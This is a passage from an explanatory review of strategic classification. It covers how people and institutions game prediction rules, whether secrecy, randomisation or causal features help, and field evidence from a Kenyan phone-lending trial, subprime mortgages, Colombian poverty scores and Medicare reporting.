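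These methods have a disappointing record. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, cite a large comparison on image data by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in which no method designed for new conditions, including IRM, consistently beat ordinary training on pooled data. A 2023 comparison on tabular data found a similar result. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that most current methods do about as well as ordinary training on the Wilds benchmark, although its own causality-based method did better on almost all the datasets.

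### Do causal features work better in new places?

Nastl and Hardt tested the simpler idea of choosing causal features by hand. They collected 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covers several *domains*, such as different groups of people, so they could train models on some domains and test them on another.

For each task, they used earlier research to sort the features by their causal relation to the outcome. In predicting diabetes, for example, they counted education and past smoking as causal. They counted obesity as only "arguably causal", because insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure was *anti-causal*, meaning that diabetes helps cause it. For the main comparison, they trained about 42,000 models using many kinds of algorithm.

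Models that used every feature were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, within statistical error, in both familiar and new domains. In seven tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly less in new domains than that of models that used only the causal features. In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding even these to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains. IRM and four other causal methods were tried in the eight tasks with enough data, and never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of six tasks.

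The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because the causal sets were small. To predict hospital deaths, Nastl and Hardt used five causal features out of 7,491. In seven tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome. But the larger sets of arguably causal features didn't beat the full sets either. They also tried 500 random subsets for each task, and almost none significantly beat the full set. The exceptions came from the task of predicting whether students answer a question correctly, and all left out the skill the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause.

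Nastl and Hardt stress that the results don't contradict causal theory, which guarantees that a rule using all the causes has the smallest possible worst-case error when other conditions may change without limit. This guarantee implies little about error under mild changes, and it requires the dataset to contain every cause. Causal relations may also hold less widely than people expect. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes seemed to help pupils much more in Tennessee than in California.

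Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the datasets were a poor test of the theory. In three tasks with especially large gaps between the two kinds of model, they found that many features Nastl and Hardt had called causal, such as place of birth in the income task, had some of the least stable relations to the label, while many non-causal features were very stable. They argue that either some features had been misclassified or hidden causes differed between domains.

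They also created synthetic data on which models using only causal features do better. In a simple version, the label is *x* + *sr* plus noise, where *x* is the causal feature, *r* is the non-causal one, and *x*, *r* and the noise each have a variance of 1. The training data have *s* = 1. If *s* stays at 1, a model using both features has a squared error of 1 and a model using only *x* has an error of 2. If *s* changes to −1, the errors are 5 and 2, respectively. The model using only *x* does better once *s* falls below one half, which means the link between *r* and the label has lost more than half its strength.

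This shows that a stable feature can beat an unstable one, but it shows little about causes. In the formula, *x* and *r* differ only in that the effect of *r* changes, so the formula would work equally well if *r* were a cause whose effect varied from place to place. Machlanski and colleagues also don't offer a real dataset on which causal features do better, which is what Nastl and Hardt asked for. The two sides agree on more than the titles suggest, since both think that the theory's assumptions fail in these datasets and that stable non-causal features are worth using.

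### Why this doesn't settle the strategic case

Nastl and Hardt tested accidental changes, in which people were not responding to the models being tested, so a non-causal feature could stay reliable however much weight a model gave it. Once a lender uses a model, borrowers have a reason to change that feature, and the reason gets stronger as the model gives the feature more weight.

The made-up data illustrate the difference. Suppose that *s* stays at 1 everywhere, so that in every domain tested, the rule that uses both features has an error of 1 and the rule that uses only *x* has an error of 2. The lender then announces the rule. Nobody can change *x*, but people can raise *r*, and they differ in gaming ability as in the college example, with a manipulability of 3. The rule that uses both features at full weight now has an error of 10, while the rule that uses only *x* still has an error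 of 2. A rule that gives *r* a third of its original weight does best of the three, with an error of about 1.56.

Nobody could have predicted this from the earlier tests, because the results would have been the same if *r* had been impossible to change. Invariance methods have the same limitation, since a feature that nobody had a reason to game in any of the past datasets can look stable until a decision depends on it. Góis and colleagues found that causal features have their clearest advantage when agents are willing to change a lot, a condition that Nastl and Hardt's datasets weren't designed to test.

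Their results are still a reason for caution about causal rules. The strategic theorems assume that a causal feature keeps its relation to the label, but many features that experts would call causal didn't keep it across these datasets. A lender who relies only on income is safer from gaming, but income may still predict repayment differently in another region. To compare the two kinds of rule under manipulation, researchers would have to deploy both, let people respond, and record who repays.

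## What if the rule is hidden or the costs are unknown?

In most models of strategic classification, both sides have a lot of information. The applicants know how many books the school requires, and the school knows what a book costs. In practice, applicants often have to guess the rule, and the school has to guess how far they will go to satisfy it.

### Does secrecy protect a rule?

The argument for secrecy is that people can't aim at a threshold they don't know. Companies also have commercial reasons to hide their rules. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) mentions the credit-scoring firms FICO, Experian and Equifax, which treat their formulas as trade secrets. The paper adds that some models are too complex for anyone to understand fully.

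But outsiders can often work out a hidden classifier from its decisions, as Hardt and colleagues warned in their original paper. In Germany, the OpenSCHUFA project collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the credit bureau SCHUFA's formula. Decision-makers may also be required to explain their decisions. US lenders, for example, must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, which reveals part of the rule.

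Secrecy tends to leave people with a rough idea of the rule, which can be worse for the decision-maker than if they knew it exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the *price of opacity* as the rule's error rate when people respond to their guess of it, minus its error rate when they respond to the rule itself.

The school in the earlier example requires 70 books because it expects qualified applicants with fewer to buy the rest. Suppose it keeps the number secret and everyone guesses 69. An applicant who owns 60 buys nine more, stops at 69 and is rejected. All 19 qualified applicants who own 51 to 69 books are rejected because they end up at the guessed threshold, just short of the real one. The price of opacity is therefore 19 percentage points, although the guess is wrong by only one book. If everyone guesses 71 instead, the only qualified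 applicant rejected is the one with 51 books, who doesn't think buying 20 more is worthwhile.

Hiding the rule can also reduce the school's mistakes. If the school naively requires 51 books and everyone guesses 50, the unqualified applicants stop one book short and the school makes no mistakes, compared with 19 under an open rule. Ghalme and colleagues prove that, in their model, everyone affected by secrecy would have been admitted under an open rule but is now rejected. Secrecy helps the decision-maker if those people are mostly unqualified, but a strategy-robust rule already keeps most unqualified people out.

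"Strategic Classification in the Dark" also shows that hiding the rule must increase the number of mistakes if it changes the outcome for more than twice as many people as the open rule misjudges. Hiding the rule can correct at most all of the open rule's mistakes, and every other outcome it changes is a new mistake, so the new mistakes outnumber the corrected ones.

Ghalme and colleagues tested the effect of hiding the rule on 20,222 loan applications from the lending platform Prosper. Simulated borrowers inferred a strategy-robust rule from other applicants' results. When each borrower saw only a few results, accuracy was about nine percentage points lower than when borrowers could see the rule. It was still about four points lower when each saw 4,096 results. The labels were the platform's own risk ratings, so the experiment doesn't measure actual repayment.

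Secrecy was hardest on borrowers with few connections. One simulated borrower would have got a loan without changing any features, but nearly all of this borrower's contacts had failed to get one. The borrower drew the wrong conclusion from this, changed the features and was denied the loan. A lender could plan for people's guesses if it knew them, but Ghalme and colleagues consider this less realistic, because hiding the rule also makes it harder for the lender to foresee how people will respond.

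### Revealing part of the rule

A decision-maker can also narrow down the possible rules without saying which one it uses. One of Cohen and colleagues' examples can be described as an exam whose scale is too short. Without coaching, applicants' scores would be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those who would score at least 95 are qualified. Coaching costs 0.02 per point gained, and passing is worth 1. If the college announces a pass mark of 100, everyone who would score more than 50 without coaching can reach it with coaching, and the college judges only 55% of applicants correctly. No other announced pass mark gives higher accuracy.

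Now suppose the college says only that the pass mark is either 90 or 100, and applicants think 90 is nine times as likely. Someone who would score 92 already expects a 90% chance of passing, and won't pay 0.16 to raise it by ten percentage points. Someone who would score 97 will pay 0.06 for the same gain. The real mark is 100, so exactly the qualified applicants pass.

This works only because applicants are wrong about the odds. Those who would score between 46 and 89 without coaching pay to raise their scores to 90 and always fail, and next year's applicants will probably find out.

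*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* models agents who know the possible rules but not how likely each one is. For example, a firm might announce that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, but not which. In this model, candidates prepare only if doing so guarantees a pass either way. That takes little effort for someone already good at both, but may take too much for someone good at only one. On artificial data built to show the effect, a strategy-robust rule had an accuracy of 88.4% when it was fully public, 94.5% when agents knew only that it was one of two rules, and 99.2% when it was one of three. The effect would be weaker if candidates were willing to gamble on one topic.

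More ambiguity isn't always better. On US census data about employment, accuracy stopped rising once ambiguity reached a moderate level. Enough ambiguity would stop everyone from changing their features, including qualified people whose changes correct the rule's mistakes. The rule also has to be designed with the ambiguity in mind. A rule trained for full disclosure soon fell to 50% accuracy when ambiguity was added afterwards.

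### Deciding at random

A decision-maker can publish everything and still leave applicants uncertain by deciding partly at random. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which half of the applicants are qualified and have a high value of the only feature. The rest are unqualified and have a low value, which they can raise at a cost of 0.5, while acceptance is worth 1. Every fixed rule accepts everyone or no one, so it is right half the time. Suppose the decision-maker instead accepts everyone with a high value and a random half of those with a low one. Raising the feature then adds 0.5 to the chance of acceptance and costs 0.5, so nobody does it. The decision-maker is right about all the qualified applicants and half of the others, or 75% overall.

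The same idea works for the school, where a book costs 0.1 and admission is worth 2. Nobody buys books if each extra one raises the chance of admission by at most five percentage points. The school could reject everyone with 40 books or fewer, admit everyone with 60 or more, and raise the chance steadily in between. This rule would make five mistakes per 100 applicants on average, compared with none at a threshold of 70, but nobody would spend anything. Braverman and Garg prove that, for a broad class of costs, a rule that gives nobody a reason to change is best for a decision-maker who gives qualified applicants' spending the same weight as mistakes.

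Random rules are hard to stick to. Once nobody buys books, the school could sort everyone perfectly by secretly switching to a threshold of 51. Braverman and Garg prove that every random rule that is more accurate than the best fixed rule gives the school a similar reason to switch. The law may also require identical decisions for identical applicants. And if two colleges each independently admit an applicant with probability one half, the applicant has a 75% chance of getting into at least one, so colleges would need to coordinate.

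Braverman and Garg suggest making the feature noisy instead. In their two-value example, suppose half of the applicants with a low value appear by chance to have a high one. A decision-maker who accepts everyone with an apparently high value is again right 75% of the time. The decision-maker doesn't have to promise to follow this rule, because two thirds of the people who appear to have a high value are qualified and the decision-maker can't tell which. An institution could create this noise by limiting the information it receives.

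Noise can also reduce unfairness. In another of their models, two groups are equally qualified but have different manipulation costs. The most accurate fixed rule makes more mistakes about the smaller group, whether that group's costs are higher or lower. The right amount of noise makes the two groups' error rates equal and in some cases also improves overall accuracy.

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, study rules that pick one of several classifiers at random for each person. Suppose a firm tosses a coin to decide which of two tests an applicant must pass for a job worth 2. An applicant who could prepare for either test at a cost of 1.5 would do so if they knew which test was coming. They don't prepare when the test is random, because preparing for one test gives them only a half chance of the job, which is worth 1. For the same reason, an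 applicant who can already pass one test doesn't prepare for the other at that cost. Other applicants find it worthwhile to prepare for one test but not both, and half of them get the one they didn't prepare for.

On three datasets with simulated responses, the best mixture of two decision trees (classifiers that ask a series of yes-or-no questions) beat the best single tree by up to 8, 13 and 15 percentage points. The advantage appeared only when gaming was neither very easy nor very hard, and adding more trees helped little.

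Geary and Gouk also tested how long secrecy lasts. On card fraud data, a secret fixed tree at first did at least as well as the public mixture. After simulated agents had shared about 100 results, they had largely worked out which tree it was, and its accuracy fell below the mixture's. Agents who know everything about the mixture still can't tell which tree will be drawn to classify them, but they have to trust that the draw is honest, which may require an audit.

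Uncertainty can also come from a classifier that sometimes abstains from making a prediction. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) finds that abstaining can deter manipulation by raising its cost, provided that cost was already fairly high but not prohibitive.

### When the decision-maker misjudges the costs

Even if everyone knows the rule, the decision-maker may not know how much it costs people to respond to it. A small error does little harm in the books example. If a book costs 0.09 instead of the assumed 0.1, a threshold of 70 admits three unqualified applicants. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2024) shows that the harm can be far worse with several features. For any two different sets of relative costs, however similar, there is a population where each set has a perfect rule, but a rule that is perfect under one set is right only half the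 time under the other.

A second result covers ordinary bell-shaped data, unlike the deliberately awkward population above. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are good borrowers, with scores averaging 3, and half are bad borrowers, with scores averaging −3. The standard deviation is 1 in each group, and a loan is worth 2 to an applicant. If raising a score by one point costs 1 and the lender assumes 1.1, its estimate of how far applicants can raise their scores is off by only 0.18 points, and the lender loses almost no accuracy. If a point costs 0.2 and the lender assumes 0.3, it expects applicants to raise their scores by up to 6.7 points when they can raise them by 10. It therefore sets its threshold too low and approves about 63% of the bad borrowers. Its error rate is about 32%, compared with 0.1% at the right threshold.

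The error in the cost is 0.1 in both cases, but it does more harm when the cost is low, because the distance people can move depends on one divided by the cost. Small errors can also add up over many features.

A school that assumes gaming is cheaper than it is, in order to be safe, can reject qualified applicants, because they also need to respond to the rule. If the school assumes that a book costs an applicant 0.05 when it really costs 0.1, it sets a threshold of 90, which rejects 20 qualified applicants.

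Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose a *minimax* method, which picks the rule whose worst result over a range of plausible costs is least bad. If a book costs between 0.05 and 0.1, a threshold of 70 or 90 could lead to 20 mistakes, but a threshold of 80 leads to at most 10.

With many features, an algorithm has to search for such a rule. It finds the plausible costs under which the current rule does worst, adjusts the rule to do better under those costs, and repeats. It also penalizes the rule according to how much an agent could raise its score through changes worth making. This penalty discourages large weights on features that are easy to change, and it makes the loss convex, so gradient descent can find the minimum. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that the algorithm approaches the best worst-case value of this penalized loss, which is a proxy for the error rate. They also show that taking four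 times as many steps roughly halves the guaranteed gap.

The method suits decisions where a bad first attempt would be unacceptable, such as a vaccination policy during an epidemic. Its guarantee may fail if the range of costs is too narrow to include the true ones, but a wide range may force the decision-maker to accept a mediocre rule.

### Learning from repeated responses

A decision-maker who can frequently change the rule may be able to learn from agents' responses instead. Researchers usually measure success by *regret*, the total loss so far minus the total loss of the best single rule in hindsight. In strategic classification, the comparison must account for how agents would have responded differently to that rule. If a lender makes 60 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and the best fixed rule would have made 20, the regret is 40, or 0.04 per decision. A learning method works in the long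 run if regret per decision shrinks toward zero.

*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong et al., 2018) shows that a decision-maker can learn a good classifier without ever seeing agents' true features or costs, which may differ from one agent to the next. It sees only the features each agent presents and, afterwards, the label. The result covers a broad family of costs but assumes that only agents with the undesirable label, such as spammers, change their features. Under that assumption, every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum, which may not hold if agents with the good label also respond.

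Later work often limits the number of mistakes directly, assuming that some rule under consideration would make no mistakes after agents responded to it. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, summarize results from 2023 and 2024 showing that the number of mistakes need not exceed roughly *k* × *L*. Here *k* is the largest number of feature values any one agent can reach, and *L* is the number of mistakes the best method might have to make if nobody manipulated anything. With *k* = 20 and *L* = 6, the limit is on the order of 120, no matter how many agents arrive. No deterministic method can guarantee much better.

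Learning in this sense is possible whenever both numbers are finite. But *L* is infinite even for thresholds on a continuous scale, because an adversary can keep choosing cases that the learner's current guess misclassifies.

Shao and colleagues then ask whether hiding the current rule helps. In their model, agents see only past rules, as college applicants may know earlier cutoffs. They respond to a weighted average of those rules. Secrecy can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by the number of starting points from which agents can reach the same feature value. It can also multiply that number of mistakes by a factor that grows with the agents' memory. This factor is 10 if each rule counts 10% less than the one after it. Mistakes can increase partly because agents who misjudge the rule may change their features without benefit, which makes it harder to infer where they started. These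 are worst cases, so they don't show that secrecy usually hurts.

A learner can also achieve low regret despite deploying some very bad rules early on. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld object that regret bounds guarantee nothing about any single deployment, and the people a lender misjudges while it learns don't benefit from its later accuracy.

### What if people respond imperfectly?

Even a decision-maker who knows the costs can go wrong by assuming that agents always make the best response. If they did, people would pile up at the threshold, but US credit scores show no such pile. Jagadeesan and colleagues add that the standard model predicts a pile even if costs differ between people, and that Yelp restaurant ratings don't show one either. Yelp rounds ratings to the nearest half star, so a restaurant just below a rounding point has a strong reason to post fake reviews, but researchers found no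 significant jump there.

The standard model's predictions are brittle because so many people react at exactly the same point. Jagadeesan and colleagues instead assume that each agent aims at a slightly wrong threshold, with errors that average zero. Responses then spread out, so a small change in the rule changes the data only slightly. They prove that this is enough for a stable rule to exist, even if some people never respond.

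The school's best threshold changes too. Suppose a third of the applicants believe the threshold is five books lower than it is, a third know it, and a third believe it is five books higher. A threshold of 70 then causes an average of eight mistakes per 100 applicants, all rejections of qualified people. A threshold of 65 causes about 6.3. As the applicants' errors about the threshold shrink toward zero, the best threshold returns to the strict one of the standard model.

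A decision-maker can estimate the costs and the spread of these errors by studying individuals, without trying out rules on everyone. But the assumption that errors average zero may fail if people share information, since one false rumor can make everyone guess 69. Publishing the rule would correct the rumor, but people might still respond imperfectly. In Björkegren and colleagues' experiment in Kenya, some people put effort into changing their behavior in the wrong direction.

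## What happens when real people face these predictions?

The Kenyan experiment is unusual because real people responded to the rules. Most tests in this field combine real records with simulated responses. A simulation can show what would happen under assumptions about how hard it is for people to change their inputs and how they react, but it can't test those assumptions. Records from lenders or welfare agencies come from people with a lot at stake, but many other things change at the same time as the rule, so it is hard to tell which changes are gaming. A field trial assigns rules at random, so a consistent difference between groups must come from the rules. The stakes are usually low, though, because researchers can't offer a mortgage or a job as the prize.

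### A trial with phone users in Kenya

Some Kenyan lenders decide on small loans by analyzing how applicants use their phones. Around the time of the trial, about 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Björkegren and colleagues describe a fraudster who spent months testing one lender with 30 SIM cards, worked out its algorithm, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money to participants, so they built an app that paid people according to what it predicted about them. They recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi, who installed the app on their own phones. It recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and the average battery level, and offered each participant a new "challenge" every week.

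The first stage measured manipulation costs. In some weeks participants received a fixed payment whatever they did, which let the researchers observe their natural behavior. In other weeks the app paid for a single behavior at a randomly chosen rate. It might pay 3 shillings, about 3 US cents, for each text sent in the evening, up to 1,000 shillings. A few of these challenges deducted money instead.

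The second stage tested complete rules. The app might offer a participant up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it classified them as a high earner. Other targets included being married and scoring above the median on an intelligence test. For yes-or-no targets like these, the ideal payment was $10 to everyone who fitted the description and nothing to everyone else.

Each rule calculated the payment from at most three behaviors. The ordinary rules came from LASSO, fitted to natural behavior. The strategy-robust rules also used the measured costs. The researchers randomly varied which kind of rule each participant faced and how much the participant knew about it. Some participants learned only the target, while others also saw the formula and could use a calculator to try out different behaviors.

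### What does it cost to change a habit?

In the researchers' cost model, a person of average gaming ability changes a behavior by an amount equal to the reward per unit divided by the behavior's cost. The table applies this formula to some of the estimates from Björkegren and colleagues' online appendix of August 2026.

| Behavior | Estimated cost | Weekly change for a reward of 1 cent per unit |
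|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 more |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 more |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 more |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 more |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.17 more |
| Average call length, in seconds | 3,108,632 | Practically none |

Texts were easy to change and calls were harder. Incoming calls were harder to change than outgoing ones, presumably because they require someone else's cooperation. Average call length is hard to change because it depends on every call. Someone who makes 50 calls a week has to talk for 50 more seconds in total to raise their average by one second. But the figure of 3.1 million probably doesn't measure that difficulty accurately. The estimation method pushes weak responses toward zero, which makes the estimated difficulty enormous, so the figure mostly reflects the fact that the researchers found no clear response.

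The estimates for single behaviors are imprecise. A direct comparison of weeks with different rewards gives 24.5 extra texts for each cent of reward, but the margin of error runs from about −7 to 56. The evidence that people responded to rewards is much stronger when the rewarded behaviors are taken together, with a p-value below 0.001.

Rewarding one behavior sometimes seemed to change another. For example, paying people for missed incoming calls also increased the number of texts they sent, perhaps because they were asking friends to call. But only about 5% of such side effects were statistically significant, roughly what chance would produce, so the researchers set all these interactions to zero when they built the rules.

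People also differed in their ability to game the predictors. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9% easier to change their behavior, but observable traits like this did not explain most of the variation. A person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behavior as a person at the 10th.

Björkegren and colleagues found that these differences grew nearly in proportion to how easy a behavior was to change. For a reward of 1 cent each, one person might send 19 extra texts while another, who finds gaming twice as easy, sends 38. The same two people would receive only 0.6 and 1.2 extra calls. A rule can't correct for the gap between them, which is much larger for texts. This supports the earlier argument that a cue is protected if it is hard to change, even when everyone still games it a little.

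### Ordinary rules against robust ones

High earners tended to make more calls and send fewer texts. The ordinary income rule therefore added 0.63 cents for each call made and subtracted 0.40 cents for each text sent. It also added a little for texts received. The strategy-robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, at 0.54 cents, but reduced the weight on outgoing texts to 0.11 cents. It replaced texts received with evening texts, which were somewhat harder to change.

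The next table gives the typical error in dollars across all targets. It is the square root of the average squared difference between what the app paid a person and what an ideal rule would have paid.

| Condition | Ordinary rules | Strategy-robust rules |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to weeks without incentives | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Disclosed, predicted from measured costs | $7.78 | $4.02 |
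| Disclosed, actual | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The ordinary rules did slightly better on unmanipulated behavior, as theory predicts. When participants could see the formula, the robust rules had 11% lower error, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). For the income target alone, the difference was 19 cents, but with only 164 weekly observations it could easily be due to chance. When the rules were hidden, the two kinds performed similarly.

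Compared with keeping the ordinary rules hidden, disclosing them raised error by 23%, while switching to robust rules and disclosing those raised it by 9.3%. Compared with keeping the robust rules hidden, disclosing them raised error by about 11%. A lender that has to explain its decisions could therefore avoid more than half of the added error by switching to robust rules, though the margin of error on that reduction is wide.

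For the ordinary rules, the cost model predicted an error of $7.78, more than twice the error without gaming, but participants gamed them much less than it predicted. Its prediction for the robust rules was close. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the method works because it avoids rules that are prone to manipulation, rather than because it forecasts exactly how much people will manipulate them. If so, a decision-maker may not need precise cost estimates.

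The model ranked the disclosed rules much better when it included unexplained differences in people's gaming ability. Without those differences, it did no better than a model that assumed no gaming. This is some of the best field evidence for muddling, the loss of information that Frankel and Kartik derived in theory.

### How far does the result reach?

The rules predicted poorly even without gaming. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or in intelligence scores (R² of about 0.03). A predictor this weak has a typical error only about 1.5% smaller than that of guessing the average for everyone. For the intelligence target, paying everybody $5 would have an error of about $5.00, compared with an expected error of $4.97 for the ordinary rule without gaming. The trial is therefore better evidence about how people respond to rules than about whether a robust rule can preserve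 a useful prediction. The researchers attribute the weak predictions to having a small group of fairly similar users, whom they observed only briefly.

The stakes were also small. Payments averaged $3 to $4 a week, and gaming changed only part of that. Given the measured costs of gaming, a person of average gaming ability who responded perfectly to the ordinary income rule would have gained about five cents. Each challenge lasted only a week, so people had little time to discover or share tricks. A fraudster with months to work and $30,000 to gain would probably behave differently.

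The researchers also chose the targets partly because the ordinary and robust rules for them differed enough to compare. This makes sense when an experiment can test only a few targets, but it probably makes the average benefit look larger than it would be for randomly chosen targets.

The researchers later discovered that the cost estimates behind the trial's robust rules were not the best fit to the data, and that most of these rules used a slightly incorrect distribution of gaming ability. The typical robust rule in the trial still had 90% of the expected advantage of its corrected version. Since these two mistakes affected only the robust rules, they probably reduced the measured benefit, if they changed it at all. The researchers also had to exclude a week because of a server failure and drop a target because of a coding error.

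The published estimates have also changed. A 2023 revision of an earlier version of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2018), estimated the loss from disclosure at 17% for ordinary rules and 6% for robust ones. Robust rules lost less in both versions, but the exact percentages are less certain than the final table might suggest.

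### Is there a cheaper way to find the costs?

Few organizations will run months of random payments before they introduce a rule. Björkegren and colleagues therefore asked 158 online workers and 13 experts to guess how Kenyans would change their phone use for money. The guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs, and they generally underestimated how hard gaming was.

Even so, the guesses were useful. The researchers used the measured costs to simulate how disclosed rules would perform. For income, the ordinary rule had an error of $3.88, a rule built from the survey guesses had an error of $3.64, and one built from the measured costs had an error of $3.59. The survey guesses thus gave about four fifths of the error reduction that the measured costs gave. For intelligence, the errors of all three rules were within two cents of one another.

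Leaving out the half of the behaviors that were easiest to change did even better on income, with an error of $3.60. In theory, a decision-maker should usually keep an easily changed cue and give it a small weight. Here, doing so was worth only about a cent for income and less than two cents for intelligence, but it could matter much more where the easily changed cues predict better.

### When the record-keeper does the gaming

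In the best-known high-stakes cases, the gaming often comes from an organization that produces the records rather than the person they describe. Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig examined one such case in *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), using US subprime mortgages issued from 1997 to 2006. During those years, lenders sold a growing share of their loans to investors, who saw recorded facts such as the borrower's credit score but not what a loan officer might have learned by talking to the borrower.

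A lender that keeps a loan has a reason to care about both kinds of information. Suppose that half of the applicants with a certain credit score have secure jobs and a 5% risk of default, while the rest have insecure jobs and a 25% risk. A careful lender finds out which applicants have secure jobs and lends only to them, so past data show a 5% default rate for this score. If the lender stops asking about jobs and lends to everyone with the score, the same score corresponds to a 15% default rate, even though the scores are all still true.

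Rajan and colleagues found that as lenders sold more loans, the interest rates they set came to depend almost entirely on the facts investors could see. A statistical model fitted to the earlier loans underestimated defaults on the later ones, especially for borrowers about whom the unrecorded information would have revealed most.

Falling house prices also caused defaults, and they may have hit some of the same borrowers hardest, so the model's errors alone can't prove that lenders' behavior was responsible. The interest rates are better evidence because lenders set them when they made the loans, so a later fall in house prices can't explain why the rates stopped reflecting unrecorded information. The study can't determine exactly how many defaults came from each cause.

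In Colombia, the government used a poverty score based on household interviews to decide who qualified for social programs. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover, in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), found a sharp drop in the number of households exactly at the cutoff, with too many scoring just on the eligible side. The drop emerged around the time local officials received the formula for the score, and it was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive.

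A recession or a better harvest would change many scores, but it wouldn't pile them up on one side of an administrative cutoff. The timing and the link with elections also point to local politics. Theory predicts this kind of pile-up, but US credit scores don't show it. One reason may be that a single official who has the formula can alter many scores with little effort, as New York's teachers could with exam scores, while each borrower has to act alone.

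A pile-up of scores close to the cutoff can show that somebody altered them, but it misses anyone whose score moved well past the cutoff. It also doesn't show how many of the households that gained were poor enough to deserve help, so it can't measure how much the score's accuracy fell.

### Which insurers exaggerate?

Private insurers in the US Medicare program receive more money for members with more diagnoses, so they have a reason to report illnesses that members don't have. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that such reporting costs taxpayers over $12 billion a year. Auditors can't check everyone, so they need to know where to look first.

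An insurer can report less illness than another and still exaggerate more. Suppose one insurer reports that 10% of its members have a disease when 5% do, and another reports 13.7% when 12% do. An auditor who looked only at the reported rates would investigate the second insurer, although the first exaggerates about three times as much.

Chang and colleagues prove that no one can infer how willing an insurer is to game from its reported rates without also knowing the true rates. But their method can rank insurers by estimating what each would have reported for the same patients. To do this, it compares members with similar ages, medical histories and other recorded characteristics. An insurer that consistently reports more diabetes among comparable people ranks as more suspect.

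The method works only if the records include everything relevant that differs between the insurers' members, and if gaming is the only reason for any difference that remains. An insurer with more thorough doctors would also report more disease, because they would find more. The ranking can't separate that insurer from one that invents diagnoses, so it can help auditors choose whom to investigate but isn't proof of gaming.

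In simulated data with 20 agents, where the two assumptions held, the best version of the method found 86% of the five worst offenders with seven audits. A standard method that looks for unusual records found 52%. When the agents that gamed most tended to have healthier patients, ranking agents by their reported rates did worse than choosing at random. When all agents had similar patients, the standard method did slightly better than the new one.

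The test on real data is much weaker. The researchers had no insurers' claims, so they used the records of 37,893 patients whose doctors and hospitals billed Medicare directly, and treated each US state as one agent. They compared their ranking of the states with 104 statistics about health care. States with more for-profit providers tended to rank higher, which fits the suspicion that profit encourages exaggeration. The strongest of these correlations was 0.29, with a p-value of 0.036. But about four of 104 unrelated statistics would be expected to correlate at least that strongly by chance, so the result is a reason for further research and doesn't establish who exaggerates.

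### How do people misread a rule?

To game a rule, people have to work out what it rewards. In the Kenyan trial, participants who knew only the target often guessed wrong. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behavior went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% for participants who saw the formula. Most individual changes were too small or uncertain to distinguish from chance, but the contrast helps explain why hiding the ordinary rules protected them so well.

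Knowing the formula doesn't guarantee a perfect response. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) models people who know which features matter but misjudge how much. In its user study, participants divided a limited budget among improvements to several features. They tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. The bias was stronger when the rule had more features or more unequal weights. Some participants also put too much of their budget into whichever feature started lowest, even when the weights were similar.

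For example, suppose a college weights mathematics at 0.7 and reading at 0.3, and requires a combined score of 60. Applicants believe the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. They improve both scores in whatever mix seems easiest, and each further point takes more effort than the last.

| Applicant | Mathematics and reading at first | True combined score at first | What the applicant believes it is | True combined score after the effort |
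|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger in reading | 40 and 70 | 49 | 52 | 57.3, rejected |
| Stronger in mathematics | 60 and 30 | 51 | 48 | 63.5, admitted |

The applicant who is stronger in reading thinks the goal is closer than it is, stops too early and gets nothing for the effort. The other applicant thinks the goal is further away than it is and does more than necessary. Ebrahimi and colleagues also describe people who don't try because they think they have already passed, and people who give up because they think they can't pass.

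These mistakes can help or hurt the decision-maker, depending on who makes them. They help when they keep unqualified people from gaming the rule successfully. But qualified people also have to respond to a strict rule, and if they misjudge it and fall short while unqualified people still get in, the decision-maker would do better with applicants who gamed perfectly.

The study tests real people's judgment, though on features and costs that the researchers designed. Borrowers who follow their credit scores for years may learn the weights better than someone who sees a rule for the first time. But they may also rely on bad advice for years, so experience won't necessarily correct the bias.

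### Rules built for perfectly rational people

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao et al., 2026) adds other well-known biases to the theory. One is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. In the paper's simulations, people treat a cost as 2.25 times its actual size.

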